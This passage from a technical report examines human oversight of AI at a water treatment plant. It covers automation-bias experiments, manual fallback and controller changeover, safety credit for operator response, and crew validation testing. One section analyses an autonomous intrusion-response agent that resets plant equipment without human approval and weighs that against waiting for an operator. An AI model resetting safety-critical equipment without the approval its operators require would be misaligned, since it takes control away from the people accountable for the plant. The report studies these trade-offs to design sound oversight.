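Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten cases to 58% in the last ten. The AI was wrong in all of the last ten, and each case had only two possible answers, so participants overrode 58% of its errors there. Random guessing would have averaged 50%. Afterwards, only 12.5% of participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

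Half of the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's answer, and could then revise their choice. In the last ten cases, 52% of this group's final answers were correct, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first, although designers often recommend having people form their own opinion first. The group's initial classifications stayed about as accurate throughout, so many participants abandoned correct answers after seeing the AI's. Their confidence in their own judgment fell faster than their trust in the AI, and Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves when they should have doubted the system.

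Even when the AI worked well, physicians using it did worse than the AI alone, which was right 90% of the time in the first ten cases. When the AI was bad, they improved on its answers but did worse than they would have without it. A utility that claims its operators and detector work better together than either does alone needs to compare their joint performance with each, and it can measure the operators alone only by testing some of them with the detector switched off.

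Judging heart sounds differs from overseeing a dosing pump. Participants had no other measurements to consult, while a plant operator can compare several instruments or ask for a sample. On the other hand, participants had no competing tasks and knew that they were in a study. Individuals' difficulty in noticing a slow decline seems the result most likely to carry over. Systemic oversight, such as a monthly review of false alarms, would have a better chance of spotting it. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest sharing the task with hospitals and developers, who can track the AI's outputs in bulk.

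### Green's objection

The researcher Ben Green argued in 2022 that this kind of evidence undermines policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people cannot perform the functions the policies assign to them. On this view, requiring oversight can do harm because it gives officials and the public a reason to accept a faulty system. Green proposed that agencies be required to show evidence that a form of oversight works before they rely on it.

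Sterz and colleagues find it ironic that organisations often introduce AI because they expect it to make better decisions than people, and then ask those same people to catch its errors. If the detector recognises dosing faults better than the operator does, it isn't obvious what the operator can contribute.

The experiments provide a better answer to the irony than to Green. Thirteen of 14 unaided students correctly diagnosed the fault that the AutoCAMS aid got wrong, and the physicians' first judgments stayed steady as the AI deteriorated. In those cases people could do better than the AI, but they lost much of that ability when they saw its answer. An AI that is better on average can also fail on cases that a person finds easy, particularly if the person has information that the AI lacks, such as which pump has been taken apart in the workshop.

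Defenders of oversight reply that training, task design and interfaces can make people better at it. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors, but describe the benefits of training and of showing confidence scores as inconsistent. The evidence is strongest for training in which people experience the AI failing. Task design has a mixed record, since judging first did not help the physicians. Faas and colleagues designed oversight interfaces with prospective users, which is a reasonable way to find out what overseers want but doesn't measure how many errors they would catch.

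Green's claim is too strong if it means that people cannot oversee AI at all, because 42 of the 44 AutoCAMS participants who had already encountered a wrong diagnosis rejected the next one. But the claim seems about right as a default assumption about an untested crew. In the AutoCAMS experiments, people who had received only training and a warning missed between a fifth and four fifths of the AI's first failures, and a plant owner cannot tell from a training certificate where in that range a crew falls.

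The experiments also do not show how long the benefit of practice lasts. Researchers tracked it in AutoCAMS sessions of about two hours at most, while an operator at the waterworks might wait ten years for a dosing fault that the detector misses. The utility would have to keep including such faults in exercises and use its own results to find out how soon operators stop looking for them.

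## Whether operators can stop the AI and run the plant without it

An operator who has correctly rejected the AI's output still has to make the water safe. Whether they can do so depends on what controls the dosing pump once the AI has stopped, and on whether the people on shift can run the pump.

### What an intervention needs

An intervention has five parts. A utility can test each one separately, but the intervention fails if any part is missing.

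| Part | What would demonstrate it at the waterworks | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to act | The night-shift operator disconnects the AI in an unannounced trial without phoning for permission | The procedure grants the authority, but operators expect trouble for using it |
| A working control | The pump stops following the AI within seconds of the stop command, even when the AI's own server has frozen | The stop button sends its request to the software that has failed |
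| A known safe state | Engineers show which settings keep the water safe, at each level of demand, and for how long | The chosen state is safe only in normal conditions |
| A fallback controller or manual procedure | The fallback keeps the dose in range after a real changeover | Nobody has updated its settings since the AI took over |
| Enough skilled staff | Every shift can run the fallback at minimum staffing, alongside its other work | Only one or two veterans know how |

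It is hard to choose a safe state for a dosing pump. Stopping the pump sends out untreated water, and running it at full speed overdoses the water. Closing the outlet protects customers only until the storage tank runs empty, when falling pressure can draw contamination into the pipes. Security Buzz's *AI Is Moving Into Operational Technology*, a trade article, lists freezing the setting as a possible fallback, along with manual control and observation only. But if the pump's speed stays fixed while water flow rises by 30%, the concentration of the dosed chemical falls by about 23%.

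In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey, 68% of respondents said that losing one or two key people would delay their incident response or put it at severe risk, according to Muncaster.

### Why stopping the AI may not make the plant safe

Stopping the AI doesn't repair a worn pump, correct a faulty sensor or remove an intruder. What else the operator has to do depends on the AI's role.

With an advisory detector switched off, operators need to check the dose themselves. If they compare it with a second instrument every ten minutes, they might not find a fault until ten minutes after it starts. Switching pumps and waiting for the concentration to recover would take another five minutes. That leaves five minutes to diagnose the fault and decide what to do, which is no more than their median response time. An hourly check would be much worse, because it could find only a quarter of faults within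 15 minutes of their start.

Rejecting a recommendation leaves the process unchanged. An operator may rightly refuse to switch to a standby pump that technicians have taken apart, but the dose keeps falling until the operator corrects it another way. An auditor who counts rejected bad advice as a success should also check what the operator did next.

When operators disconnect an AI that controls the dose by adjusting the pump, something else has to take over immediately. The AI's earlier changes may also remain in effect. If it lowered the set point an hour ago, a conventional controller that keeps using that set point will maintain the wrong concentration.

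### Changing controllers without a jump

A conventional controller often calculates its output from two terms:

Pump speed = K × e + I

Here e is the gap between the set point and the measured concentration, K is a fixed multiplier, and I is a running total derived from past gaps. Suppose the AI has the pump at 60% of full speed, K × e is 1 percentage point, and I is still 45 from the last time the controller was in use. If the operator disconnects the AI, the pump drops to 46% and the dose falls by nearly a quarter. If the idle controller has instead been adding up gaps it could not correct, the total I may be so large that the pump jumps to full speed.

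Engineers avoid this with bumpless transfer, which makes the idle controller follow the AI. The controller continuously resets I to the AI's output minus K × e, which is 59 in this case. When it takes over, it calculates 59 + 1 = 60, so the pump speed doesn't change at first, and the controller then adjusts it gradually.

A smooth transfer keeps the AI's last output, even if operators disconnected the AI because of that output. The wrong dose then continues until the controller corrects it, which uses up part of the 20 minutes. If the controller relies on the same faulty sensor as the AI, it never corrects the dose. The waterworks might therefore want a smooth transfer for routine disconnections and a separate command that sets the pump straight to a pre-tested speed when the operator distrusts the current dose. Engineers can test both commands by disconnecting the AI at several flow rates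 and recording the pump speed and concentration, then repeating the trial with a false sensor reading.

### An agent that resets equipment by itself

In September 2026 the news site Help Net Security reported on an AI agent that responds to intrusions in industrial networks without human approval. *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026), a paper from KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, describes the agent. Le and Stadler built a software replica of a small plant with two servers for operator screens, an engineering workstation, two PLCs and two water tanks. In the replica, an attacker who already has access to the office network tries to reach the PLCs and tamper with the tanks.

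Every 30 seconds the agent receives six counts of data packets. One covers traffic between the parts of the network, three cover traffic between each supervisory machine and the office network, and two cover traffic between each PLC and the supervisory machines. The agent can't see the attacker or the water level. It can reset one supervisory machine, one tank's control process, or everything, or it can do nothing. A reset reboots the equipment and changes its login credentials and network address, which can briefly disrupt the plant.

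Le and Stadler recorded 40,000 of these 30-second periods, about 14 days of traffic, while they attacked the replica. They estimated that they would need about 100 million observations to learn how traffic depends on the full state of the network, so they modelled only how it depends on the attacker's latest action. The agent then trained in a faster simulation by reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the penalties its actions incur. One training run covered 5 million decisions, or nearly five years of operation, and took about an hour on an Apple laptop processor.

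The best version keeps 500 guesses about how far the intruder has got and updates them every period. Le and Stadler tested it on the replica in 20 episodes of 50 minutes against each of three attack strategies. Its total costs came close to those of an agent that could see everything, but it had trained against the same three strategies. Pogorelec (2026) points out in the news story *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* that the agent also uses a model of how the attacker behaves to update its guesses. A real intruder might not fit that model, and Le and Stadler did not study other attacks or plants.

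Every episode also included an attacker, whereas a real plant has none most of the time. At one decision every 30 seconds, the agent would make about 1.05 million decisions a year. If it needlessly reset a process in one of every 10,000 decisions, it would interrupt the plant about 105 times a year.

### Acting at once or waiting for approval

The model has no step at which a person approves a reset, but we can use its costs to estimate what such a step would be worth. Resetting a tank's process has a cost of 3, and each 30 seconds that a tank stays corrupted by the attacker has a cost of 10, so a needless reset has a lower cost than 30 seconds of tampering.

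Suppose the agent believes with probability p that a tank is corrupted. It can reset the process at once at a cost of 3, or wait n periods for an operator who always decides correctly. Waiting costs nothing if the tank is fine, and 10n + 3 if it isn't. Acting at once is cheaper on average when:

p > 3 / (10n + 3)

If approval takes five minutes, n is 10 and the agent should act on a suspicion of just 3%. Almost all resets at that level would be unnecessary.

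This result depends heavily on the cost assigned to a reset. If an interruption at the waterworks could send out unsafe water, its cost might be 300 instead of 3, and the threshold would rise to 75%. Le and Stadler leave operational safety to future work, so their costs can't settle the question for a real plant. Approval can also fail, since operators may accept bad recommendations or answer late.

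A person could intervene at several points. Before the agent goes into service, engineers could limit what it may reset and how often. During an attack, the agent could reset the engineering workstation on its own but need approval to reset a tank or the whole system. A full reset would take both screen servers and the PLCs offline, just when an operator might need to take over. Afterwards, staff would have to confirm that every device had received the new network addresses, because a screen with an old address can't control the pump. Pogorelec also suggests displaying the estimated probability that an intruder controls each machine, which a utility could do without letting software reset anything.

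Ghanem (2026), in *Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks*, proposes a more cautious design that selects changes to monitoring and access within safety constraints. Operators approve the changes, which can be undone. One test gives some reason to keep people involved for their judgment as well as their authority. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) found that learning agents on a virtual computer network outperformed an agent with hand-written rules and came closest to the performance of human operators. However, that network had no physical process to disrupt.

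### How many plants can run by hand

The most widely quoted figure on manual operation is that only 15% of industrial organisations could sustain it for more than two days. It comes from the SANS Institute's survey of 696 practitioners, published on 10 November 2026. According to Zorz, SANS asked whether critical processes could sustain safe production in manual mode for more than 48 hours without centralised SCADA or DCS control. Fifteen per cent said they were fully capable, 34% said they were partially capable, and 40% didn't know.

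These are people's opinions of their own plants, and the respondents aren't a random sample of industry. The share who didn't know may be the most informative result, because anyone who had recently tried it would know. Hinton (2026) reports in *Could The Plant Run By Hand After A Cyberattack?* that only 29% of organisations test their resilience plans at least once a year, and 16% have never formally tested them. Every security executive in a separate, smaller SANS survey expected production to continue if an attacker compromised the company's office IT, and 62% were counting on manual controls for a time. Christopher, who wrote the SANS report, doesn't count an untested assumption as a capability.

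Forty-eight hours is also a fairly low standard, since Hinton reports that 42% of ransomware incidents in the survey stopped a facility or system for at least eight days.

Water utilities gave more confident answers in an earlier SANS survey. *Critical Cybersecurity for Safer Water Management* (Parsons, 2025) reports that 61% had tested and confirmed that they could operate manually without the usual control-room screens, though with no 48-hour condition, while 39% couldn't or were unsure. In 2023 the SANS Institute found that 56% of organisations had documented and practised a plan for running manually or at reduced capacity during a cyber incident. Having such a plan is easier than sustaining full production for two days, so the fall from 56% to 15% doesn't show that plants have lost the ability.

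None of these surveys asked about losing the AI alone. A waterworks that disconnects its AI normally still has its PLCs and screens, which makes the task much easier. The harder case matters if an attack disables the AI and the supervisory system together, or if the utility has cut staff because the AI reduced their routine work.

### How fast manual skills fade

Someone who ran the dosing by hand years ago may no longer be able to do it well. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), a meta-analysis of 457 reports, estimates that people who don't use a skill lose half of what they gained from training in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and in speed after about 13 months. An operator could therefore still be quick after a year but make many more mistakes, which a drill that records only the time taken would miss.

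The averages cover many kinds of physical procedure, and skill loss isn't inevitable. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000), in *Effects of training on short- and long-term skill retention*, trained 25 people extensively on a complex control task and retested 17 of them after eight months without practice. They did not find the general decline they expected, although participants concentrated more on the main control task during complex faults. Thorough initial training may explain the result, but the sample was small and eight participants did not return.

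Refreshers help people retain a procedure, and hands-on practice seems to help most. In *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, Frank and Kluge (2018) ran three experiments in which a total of 240 engineering students learned to start up a simulated wastewater plant. The basic version had 13 steps and a three-minute limit. A week later, some students practised again, some took a skill test, some rehearsed the steps mentally or on paper, and the rest had no refresher. After another week, all of them had to start the plant without help. Each kind of refresher reduced mistakes, and practice reduced them most. So reading through the manual procedure is better than nothing, but operators should also carry it out.

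The experiment lasted only two weeks and used novices. Evidence from industry is more limited. Vogel, Conein and colleagues (2025), in *What should I do now?*, gave 24 trainee chemical technicians short refreshers in virtual reality and found that they made fewer errors and responded faster in emergency scenarios. They note that aviation and shipping have well-established refresher training, while the chemical industry has no comparable standard.

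### A fallback drill for the waterworks

Suppose the waterworks lets an AI adjust the dosing pump, with a conventional controller as the fallback. The drill below tests whether the operators on shift can take the AI out of service and keep the water safe without it. Engineers first define a test band well inside the safe range of concentrations, so that a mistake during the drill harms nobody.

| Element | What happens |
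|---|---|
| Start condition | On an ordinary night shift at minimum staffing, an engineer makes the AI command a dose slightly below the test band. The clock starts when the detector's alarm appears. |
| Observed actions | The operator checks a second instrument, disconnects the AI, confirms that the conventional controller has the pump, and restores the approved set point. |
| Time limit | The conventional controller commands the right dose within 15 minutes of the alarm, and the concentration is back in the test band within 18. |
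| Holding period | The plant runs without the AI for eight hours, including a shift change. |
| Pass criterion | The crew meets both time limits without phoning for permission, completes every action correctly, and keeps the concentration in the test band for the rest of the eight hours. |

The limits follow from the time budget, which leaves 18 minutes after the alarm. The last three minutes are for the water to recover. At peak demand, both limits are four minutes shorter.

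An engineer from outside the crew should watch the concentration throughout and end the drill if it approaches the edge of the safe range. The engineer should also record which part of the intervention failed. One pass isn't much evidence of reliability. A crew with the response times assumed earlier would be late in about one drill in eight, even if it did everything else correctly.

According to Muncaster, SANS recommends testing resilience plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant by hand. Twice a year, with short hands-on practice in between, seems more sensible for the waterworks because accuracy can fade quickly. Every shift should take part, because a pass by the most experienced crew doesn't show what the others can do. Testing whether the waterworks could also run without its supervisory system would require a longer drill, with the control-room screens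 switched off and staff stationed at the pumps. The drill could start with one treatment line for a few hours and work up to 48 hours.

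## How much risk reduction an operator's response may be credited with

Process engineers already have a way to decide how far they can rely on an operator who answers an alarm. In layer of protection analysis (LOPA), they take one accident scenario at a time, estimate how often its cause occurs, and multiply that frequency by the chance that each safeguard fails:

Accident frequency = frequency of the cause × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

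Each safeguard, or protection layer, must be able to stop the accident independently of the others. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that it won't work when needed. A layer with a PFD of 0.1 reduces risk by a factor of 10.

At the waterworks, the dosing goes wrong once a year. Suppose the owner will accept unsafe water once in 100 years and has an automatic shut-off with a PFD of 0.1. The shut-off alone reduces the frequency of unsafe water to once in 10 years. If the owner also credits the operator's response to the detector with a PFD of 0.1, the calculated frequency falls to once in 100 years, which meets the target.

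### Where the figure of 0.1 comes from

The main standard is IEC 61511, which covers safety instrumented systems in the process industries. *BS IEC 61511-3:2003* (British Standards Institution, 2003), the guidance to its first edition, gives 0.1 as the typical probability of failure on demand (PFD) for an operator's response to an alarm. In its worked example, a chemical reactor loses its cooling water and the operator has to shut off the steam. The analysts don't measure how operators respond; they use 0.1 because an operator is always in the control room and the alarm runs through a different controller from the reactor's temperature control.

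In the current edition, 0.1 is also the lowest PFD a plant can claim for a protection layer in its ordinary control system. Ed Marszal, a member of the standard's committee, explains in a podcast by the consultancy Kenexis that clause 9.3.2 limits the credited risk reduction to a factor of 10. The plant still has to show that its layer achieves that reduction.

According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance for inspectors of major-hazard sites, a plant can claim a lower probability of failure on demand (PFD) for an alarm only if it treats the alarm as a safety instrumented system. IEC 61511 then applies to the sensors, the alarm, the operator and the equipment the operator uses.

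The operator at the waterworks probably has too little time to be credited with a PFD of 0.01. *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) cites older figures for nuclear control rooms, which give a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis if the operator has at least 10 minutes and a 99% chance with 40 minutes. On those figures, a PFD of 0.01 would require 40 minutes for diagnosis alone, twice the waterworks' whole process safety time.

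### Conditions for the credit

Bridges, a process safety consultant, reports that some companies claim 0.1 as soon as they have a procedure and a training programme. Bridges argues that this is no more justified for a person than for a piece of equipment, and that the plant has to meet several conditions first.

| Condition | What it requires | At the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | No single failure disables two layers, or causes the fault and also disables the response | Doubtful, because the detector and the dosing controller share sensors |
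| Clear alarm | The signal is unambiguous | Not met, because the alarm means only that the readings are unusual |
| Defined action | Written steps for checking whether the alarm is real and for fixing or bypassing the problem | Met if operators have a fixed first step, such as switching to the standby pump |
| Enough time | Detection, decision and action usually fit into half the process safety time | Borderline |
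| Training and practice | Initial training, then perhaps one drill per operator per alarm per year | Not met until drills begin |
| Testing and audit | Evidence that operators respond correctly at least nine times in ten, and regular audits of that evidence | Not met, because real faults are too rare to provide it |

Whether the operator has enough time depends on how clear the alarm is. Bridges allows 5 minutes for a decision when the process is simple and the alarm needs little or no diagnosis, and 10 minutes when the operator has to work out the cause with a troubleshooting guide. The detector and the pump changeover take 2 minutes each, so the total is either 9 or 14 minutes. The limit is 10 minutes, which is half the process safety time.

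Bridges' scheme excludes from LOPA any novel fault that the operator has to diagnose from scratch. This is a problem for anomaly detectors, which utilities buy largely to find faults that nobody anticipated. The operator could avoid the problem by switching to the standby pump first and investigating afterwards, as long as the changeover is safe whatever the cause of the fault.

The international alarm standard, IEC 62682, sets similar conditions for alarms that protect human life. It requires documented periodic tests and both initial and refresher training, as Kemble (2022) explains in *Final element failure alarms*. If such an alarm is out of service for more than one shift, the plant normally needs an interim alarm or procedure. A detector that is offline for retraining would presumably need one too.

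### The waterworks chain

The detector catches 90% of dosing faults, and operators respond in time to 88% of those. Even if operators never misdiagnose a fault, the chain therefore works in only 0.90 × 0.88 = 79% of cases. Its PFD is 0.21, which is too high for the 0.1 credit. With the automatic shut-off as the only other layer, unsafe water would leave the plant about once in 48 years, twice as often as in the owner's analysis.

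A perfect detector would still leave a PFD of 0.12 because of the late responses. If the detector stayed the same but operators were never late or wrong, the PFD would be exactly 0.1, with no margin for a standby pump that fails to start. If operators noticed and corrected every fault that the detector missed, but were late for 12% of the others, the PFD would still be too high, at 0.11.

| Change at the waterworks | Faults detected | Responses in time | Responses correct | PFD |
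|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, every response correct | 90% | 88% | 100% | 0.21 |
| None, one response in ten wrong | 90% | 88% | 90% | 0.29 |
| Better detection | 97% | 88% | 95% | 0.19 |
| Median response time halved | 90% | 98% | 95% | 0.16 |
| Both improvements | 97% | 98% | 95% | 0.097 |
| Both, and fewer wrong responses | 97% | 98% | 98% | 0.07 |

With both improvements the chain only just qualifies, and a standby pump that failed to start one time in 100 would push the chain's probability of failure back above 0.1. The last row is a safer target. A fixed first step would improve both the speed and the correctness of the operator's response. To improve detection, the utility could add a conventional low-concentration alarm on a second sensor. If that alarm caught 70% of the faults the AI misses, the two together would catch 97% without changing the AI's threshold.

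### Why independence is hard to show

LOPA multiplies the layers' PFDs, which is correct only if the layers fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose the operator's response and the automatic shut-off each fail in 10% of faults. If the failures are unrelated, both layers fail in 1% of faults. If a shared sensor or network problem causes half of each layer's failures, both fail in at least 5%.

The most obvious difficulty for the dosing detector is that it shares sensors with the controller and the operator's screen. Suppose the concentration sensor drifts and reads too high. The controller reduces the dose, the operator's screen shows the target concentration, and the detector receives the same false reading. The detector may still flag that the pump is running slowly for the amount of water, but if it doesn't, the operator sees nothing wrong. The same sensor fault then causes the accident and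 prevents both the detector and the operator, who was supposed to catch the detector's mistake, from noticing it.

A shared network creates the same problem. If the detector's server, the alarm list and the operator's screens all depend on one network switch, a single failure can cut them all off. An intruder on that network could change the dose and falsify the readings at the same time.

Marszal says in the Kenexis podcast that IEC 61511 allows two items per scenario in the ordinary control system because the committee thought a limit of one was too restrictive. The failure that starts the accident counts as one of the two. If a fault in the dosing loop starts the accident and the detector's alarm runs through the same system, those two use up the allowance, and the automatic shut-off needs separate equipment. Marszal also warns that a hot-standby controller, a spare that takes over when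 the main one fails, is not redundancy. At the waterworks, a spare that read the same faulty sensor would produce the same error.

An anomaly detector is harder to make independent than an ordinary alarm because it compares readings from across the plant. To give it separate inputs, the utility would have to duplicate many instruments. It would be cheaper to put the credited alarm on one separate sensor, wired to its own panel, and use the anomaly detector as an extra. Kemble notes that the alarm standard may require an independent display for some safety alarms anyway.

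Two layers can also share an operator. A utility shouldn't credit an operator's response to the detector and the same operator's routine screen checks as separate layers, because a tired or distracted person may fail at both. Bridges also rules out any credit for operators correcting their own errors. If an operator causes the dosing fault by entering the wrong set point, the utility can claim credit only for someone else's response.

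### What safety standards say about AI

Once the utility credits the response to the detector's alarm, the detector becomes part of a safety function. IEC 61508, the general standard on which IEC 61511 is based, assumes that engineers specify what software must do and then check that it does. A neural network that learns from data doesn't fit that approach well.

The most detailed published guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report that India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I using existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra testing. For class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. Deep learning models are likely to be in class II or III.

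The report also defines usage levels. At level A the AI is part of the safety system, and at level B engineers use it only to develop that system. At level C it can affect a safety function indirectly, and at level D it is separated well enough that it cannot affect one. The dosing detector would be at level A if the utility credited its alarm. Without that credit it would probably be at level C, because a false alarm or the absence of an alarm could still influence how operators respond to other alarms. It could reach level D if an automatic shut-off with its own sensor provided the protection, and existing standards would then be enough whatever the AI's class. At levels A to C, the AI may learn only during development, which would rule out a detector that keeps updating its model of normal operation.

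*Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, a commentary from KAN, Germany's commission for occupational safety and standardisation, objects that usage levels ignore the actual risk from the system as a whole. A detector could be at level A whether a missed fault would spoil a batch of product or poison a town.

Human supervision doesn't solve the problem of an AI component that nobody can certify. TR 5469 lists a person who intervenes in critical situations or approves decisions as a possible safeguard, but cautions that "sometimes this does not reduce such risks to a suitable level" and that the person can introduce new risks. In its example, a driver who doesn't know the road is icy takes over from an autonomous car because it seems to be driving too carefully. The report's technical alternatives include a back-up controller without AI and fixed limits on what the AI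 can do.

An operator can still protect the plant from an uncertified AI, but the response can be credited as a separate layer of protection only if the operator learns about the fault from something other than the AI. A response to a conventional alarm on a separate sensor could qualify. An operator who waits for the AI detector's alarm can't compensate for a fault that the detector misses.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 will set requirements, whereas TR 5469 mostly describes options. According to *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from Germany's standards body, DIN, part 1 covers AI within safety functions, conventional safety functions that protect against AI, and AI that engineers use to develop safety functions. Part 3, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period in April 2026.

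Voting on the third edition of IEC 61508 closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected publication date. Until then, the 2010 edition remains current. The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* covers class I AI directly and class II only in combination with TS 22440, with no such route for class III. The draft scope of the software part, in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-3 ED3*, is less clear because it lists classes II and III without that condition.

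The new edition will probably help more with shared equipment than with operators. According to IEC, part 2 adds requirements on common cause failures, in which one event disables several components. Under BSI's draft of part 1, a person can be part of a safety-related system, but the draft doesn't cover human factors in detail.

### One number for different crews

*Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* acknowledges that many practitioners struggle to decide how much credit an alarm deserves because human behaviour is unreliable. A single PFD can also hide large differences. The 2003 guidance to IEC 61511 gives trained people a PFD between 0.01 and 0.0001 when they are not under stress, and between 0.5 and 1 when they are. A waterworks with three shifts could have two that fail 4% of the time and a night shift that fails 22% of the time. The average would be exactly 10%, but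 the night shift would fail far too often to earn credit for a PFD of 0.1.

Bridges's calculation adjusts for such differences. It starts with an error rate of 0.0008 for a task that someone performs several times a day, then multiplies it for conditions such as fatigue, confusing displays and lack of practice. In the published example, fatigue and loose communication rules multiply the rate by 6, and practising only twice a year multiplies it by another 16.5. The result is 0.079, which passes, but it would fail with only one practice a year. The multipliers are rough judgments, so a result this close to the limit is weak evidence that the operator's response meets it.

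The best reason to state a number is that a test can contradict it. If a crew with a claimed PFD of 0.1 failed four out of ten realistic drills, the claim would be hard to sustain, because a crew with that PFD would fail four or more only about one time in 80. Drills could not contradict a utility that says only that "a trained operator supervises the AI."

The claimed failure probability should also hold in the worst conditions in which the utility relies on it. At peak demand, when 23% of responses are late, the present waterworks chain would fail almost one time in three, so the utility should claim 0.1 only if the night shift can achieve it at peak demand. To show that, the utility needs to run trials with the crews themselves. Bridges also prefers drills to the multipliers, because validating a response takes about as long with either.

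## How to test oversight with real crews

Nuclear power has the most developed method for testing a crew and its equipment together. Before the NRC accepts a new control room, it expects the designer to put crews through simulated accidents and record what goes wrong. This test, called integrated system validation, treats the equipment, software, procedures and people as one system, so a failure counts whether the cause is a crew error or a misleading display.

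The performance of a complex system depends on how its parts work together. For this reason, *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997) rejected the earlier practice of treating such a system as validated once engineers had shown that its components were reliable. At the waterworks, too, a detector that passed its supplier's tests and an operator who passed a training course may still fail as a pair.

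### How NuScale tested its control room

The NRC judges these tests against criteria in *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012), usually called NUREG-0711. NuScale Power, a US reactor company, ran such a test in 2018. It wanted six operators to run 12 small reactors from one control room, but the NRC had previously allowed at most two reactors per control room, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The NRC's evaluation of the design, *Human Factors Engineering*, goes through the test criterion by criterion.

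Under NUREG-0711, designers should sample scenarios from normal operation, faults and emergencies, along with conditions that make errors more likely. They should not favour scenarios that are familiar, easy to stage or likely to end well. NuScale's scenarios included failures of instruments, displays and automation.

Participants should resemble the people who will run the plant, and designers should not pick the best performers. NuScale used 22 people. Nine had held licences to operate commercial reactors, eight had other commercial or naval nuclear experience, and five were engineers who had never operated a plant. They trained for nine weeks in the classroom and ten on the simulator, but did not practise the test scenarios. NUREG-0711 calls for training until performance has almost stopped improving, which keeps beginners' mistakes out of the results. It also means the test measures crews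 at their best, so it doesn't show how they would perform a year after their last practice.

A full-scope simulator reproduces the whole control room, including screens and procedures the scenarios don't need, and shows information with the same delays as the plant. NuScale had no plant to copy, so it checked its simulator against engineering analyses and expert judgment. Two structural columns in the simulator room could block an operator's view of some displays, but the NRC accepted them because they made the operators' job harder.

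**Measures.** NuScale recorded the state of the simulated plant, how well crews did their main tasks, and how much work the screens created. It also measured workload and situation awareness (whether operators understood what the plant was doing). NuScale used some of these measures to decide whether the design passed, and the others only to help explain a poor result.

**Acceptance criteria.** The designer sets and justifies a criterion for each measure. For tasks that directly help to prevent core damage or a large release of radioactivity, NuScale's crews had to finish within 75% of the available time. They completed the most important actions within 28% of the available time in every trial. But *Audit Summary Report for the Regulatory Audit of NuScale Power, LLC* (Chowdhury, 2019) reports that NRC staff questioned the use of ratios for short tasks. For example, a crew that has four minutes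 and uses three meets the 75% criterion with only one minute to spare.

NuScale ranked every problem from priority 1 to priority 3. Under its plan, missing a pass-or-fail criterion was a priority 1 problem, which it had to resolve before the design could count as validated. It would normally check the fix by repeating the kind of test that had revealed the problem.

The scripted automation failures are the part most relevant to AI. NRC staff watched some of them and concluded that the screens let operators tell whether the automation was working. The published evaluation doesn't include the share of failures that crews noticed, which a plant owner would need to know for an AI detector.

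### A failure without a retest

In one scenario, both crews failed to declare the right level of emergency within 15 minutes. That met the definition of a priority 1 problem, but NuScale moved it to priority 2, arguing that features of the test had contributed and that the reactor had stayed safe. According to Chowdhury, NRC staff worried that operators might be unable to carry out the emergency plan in a more serious event. The staff checked that the displays contained the necessary information, then accepted better training as the solution.

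Nobody tested whether the training worked. The NRC reasoned that both crews now knew emergency declarations mattered, so retesting them would reveal little. That is true of those two crews, but a new crew could have taken the retest. The NRC also noted that whoever eventually runs the plant is responsible for training.

NuScale's summary therefore lists no priority 1 problems, even though both crews missed a criterion in the same scenario. NuScale also used members of its design team as observers, alongside two independent ones. A utility should publish the number of failures before anyone reclassifies them, and someone outside the project should decide what counts as a failure.

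### Two crews per scenario

NuScale planned to run each scenario with at least two crews. NRC staff objected that this gave too few chances to find problems and too little basis for predicting how real crews would perform. Two successes would indeed be weak evidence, because even if crews in general failed a scenario 78% of the time, two crews would both succeed about one time in 20. Three crews would all succeed about as often if the failure rate were 63%.

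NuScale replied that its reactors rarely need operators. After any accident the reactors are designed to withstand, automatic systems keep them safe for at least 72 hours without human action. The company's risk analysis identified only six control-room actions that could help in even rarer accidents, and each of the three crews would perform all six at least once. The NRC accepted this because the 1997 guidance allows fewer trials when safety depends less on people.

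The waterworks has no automatic shut-off and depends on its operator, so by the same reasoning it needs more trials than NuScale. Nuclear validation is therefore a good method for utilities, but they can't copy its sample size.

Small samples are common in this field because trained operators are scarce. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes NRC research that used college students on simplified tasks to get enough participants. Such studies may help compare two screen designs, but they can't show whether a utility's own night shift will catch a fault.

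### A test for the waterworks

NUREG-0711 suits new reactors and major safety upgrades. Braarud, Svengren and colleagues (2019) note that smaller projects have little guidance and propose scaling the validation to the upgrade. The NRC's *Development of Scalable Human Factors Engineering Review Plans* (2026) similarly concentrates reviews on the human actions that matter most for safety and are hardest to perform reliably. The waterworks could likewise limit its test to dosing faults.

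Suppose it has the anomaly detector, the diagnostic aid described earlier, and a simulator that copies the operators' screens. The test team runs comparable scenarios under three conditions:

- **AI alone.** Software obeys the AI, switching to the standby pump at every alarm and doing nothing otherwise. This needs no crew, so engineers can repeat it as often as they like.
- **Crew alone.** Operators have their ordinary screens and alarms, with the AI switched off.
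- **Both together.** Operators use the AI as they would on a normal shift.

A crew that has seen a scenario once will recognise it, so each condition needs a different version, such as the same pump fault at another flow rate. The order of scenarios should also vary between crews. O'Hara and colleagues illustrate a Latin square for three crews and three scenarios, in which each scenario comes first for one crew, second for another and third for the remaining crew.

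The test covers each kind of AI error, along with normal operation.

| Scenario | What the test team stages | Correct response |
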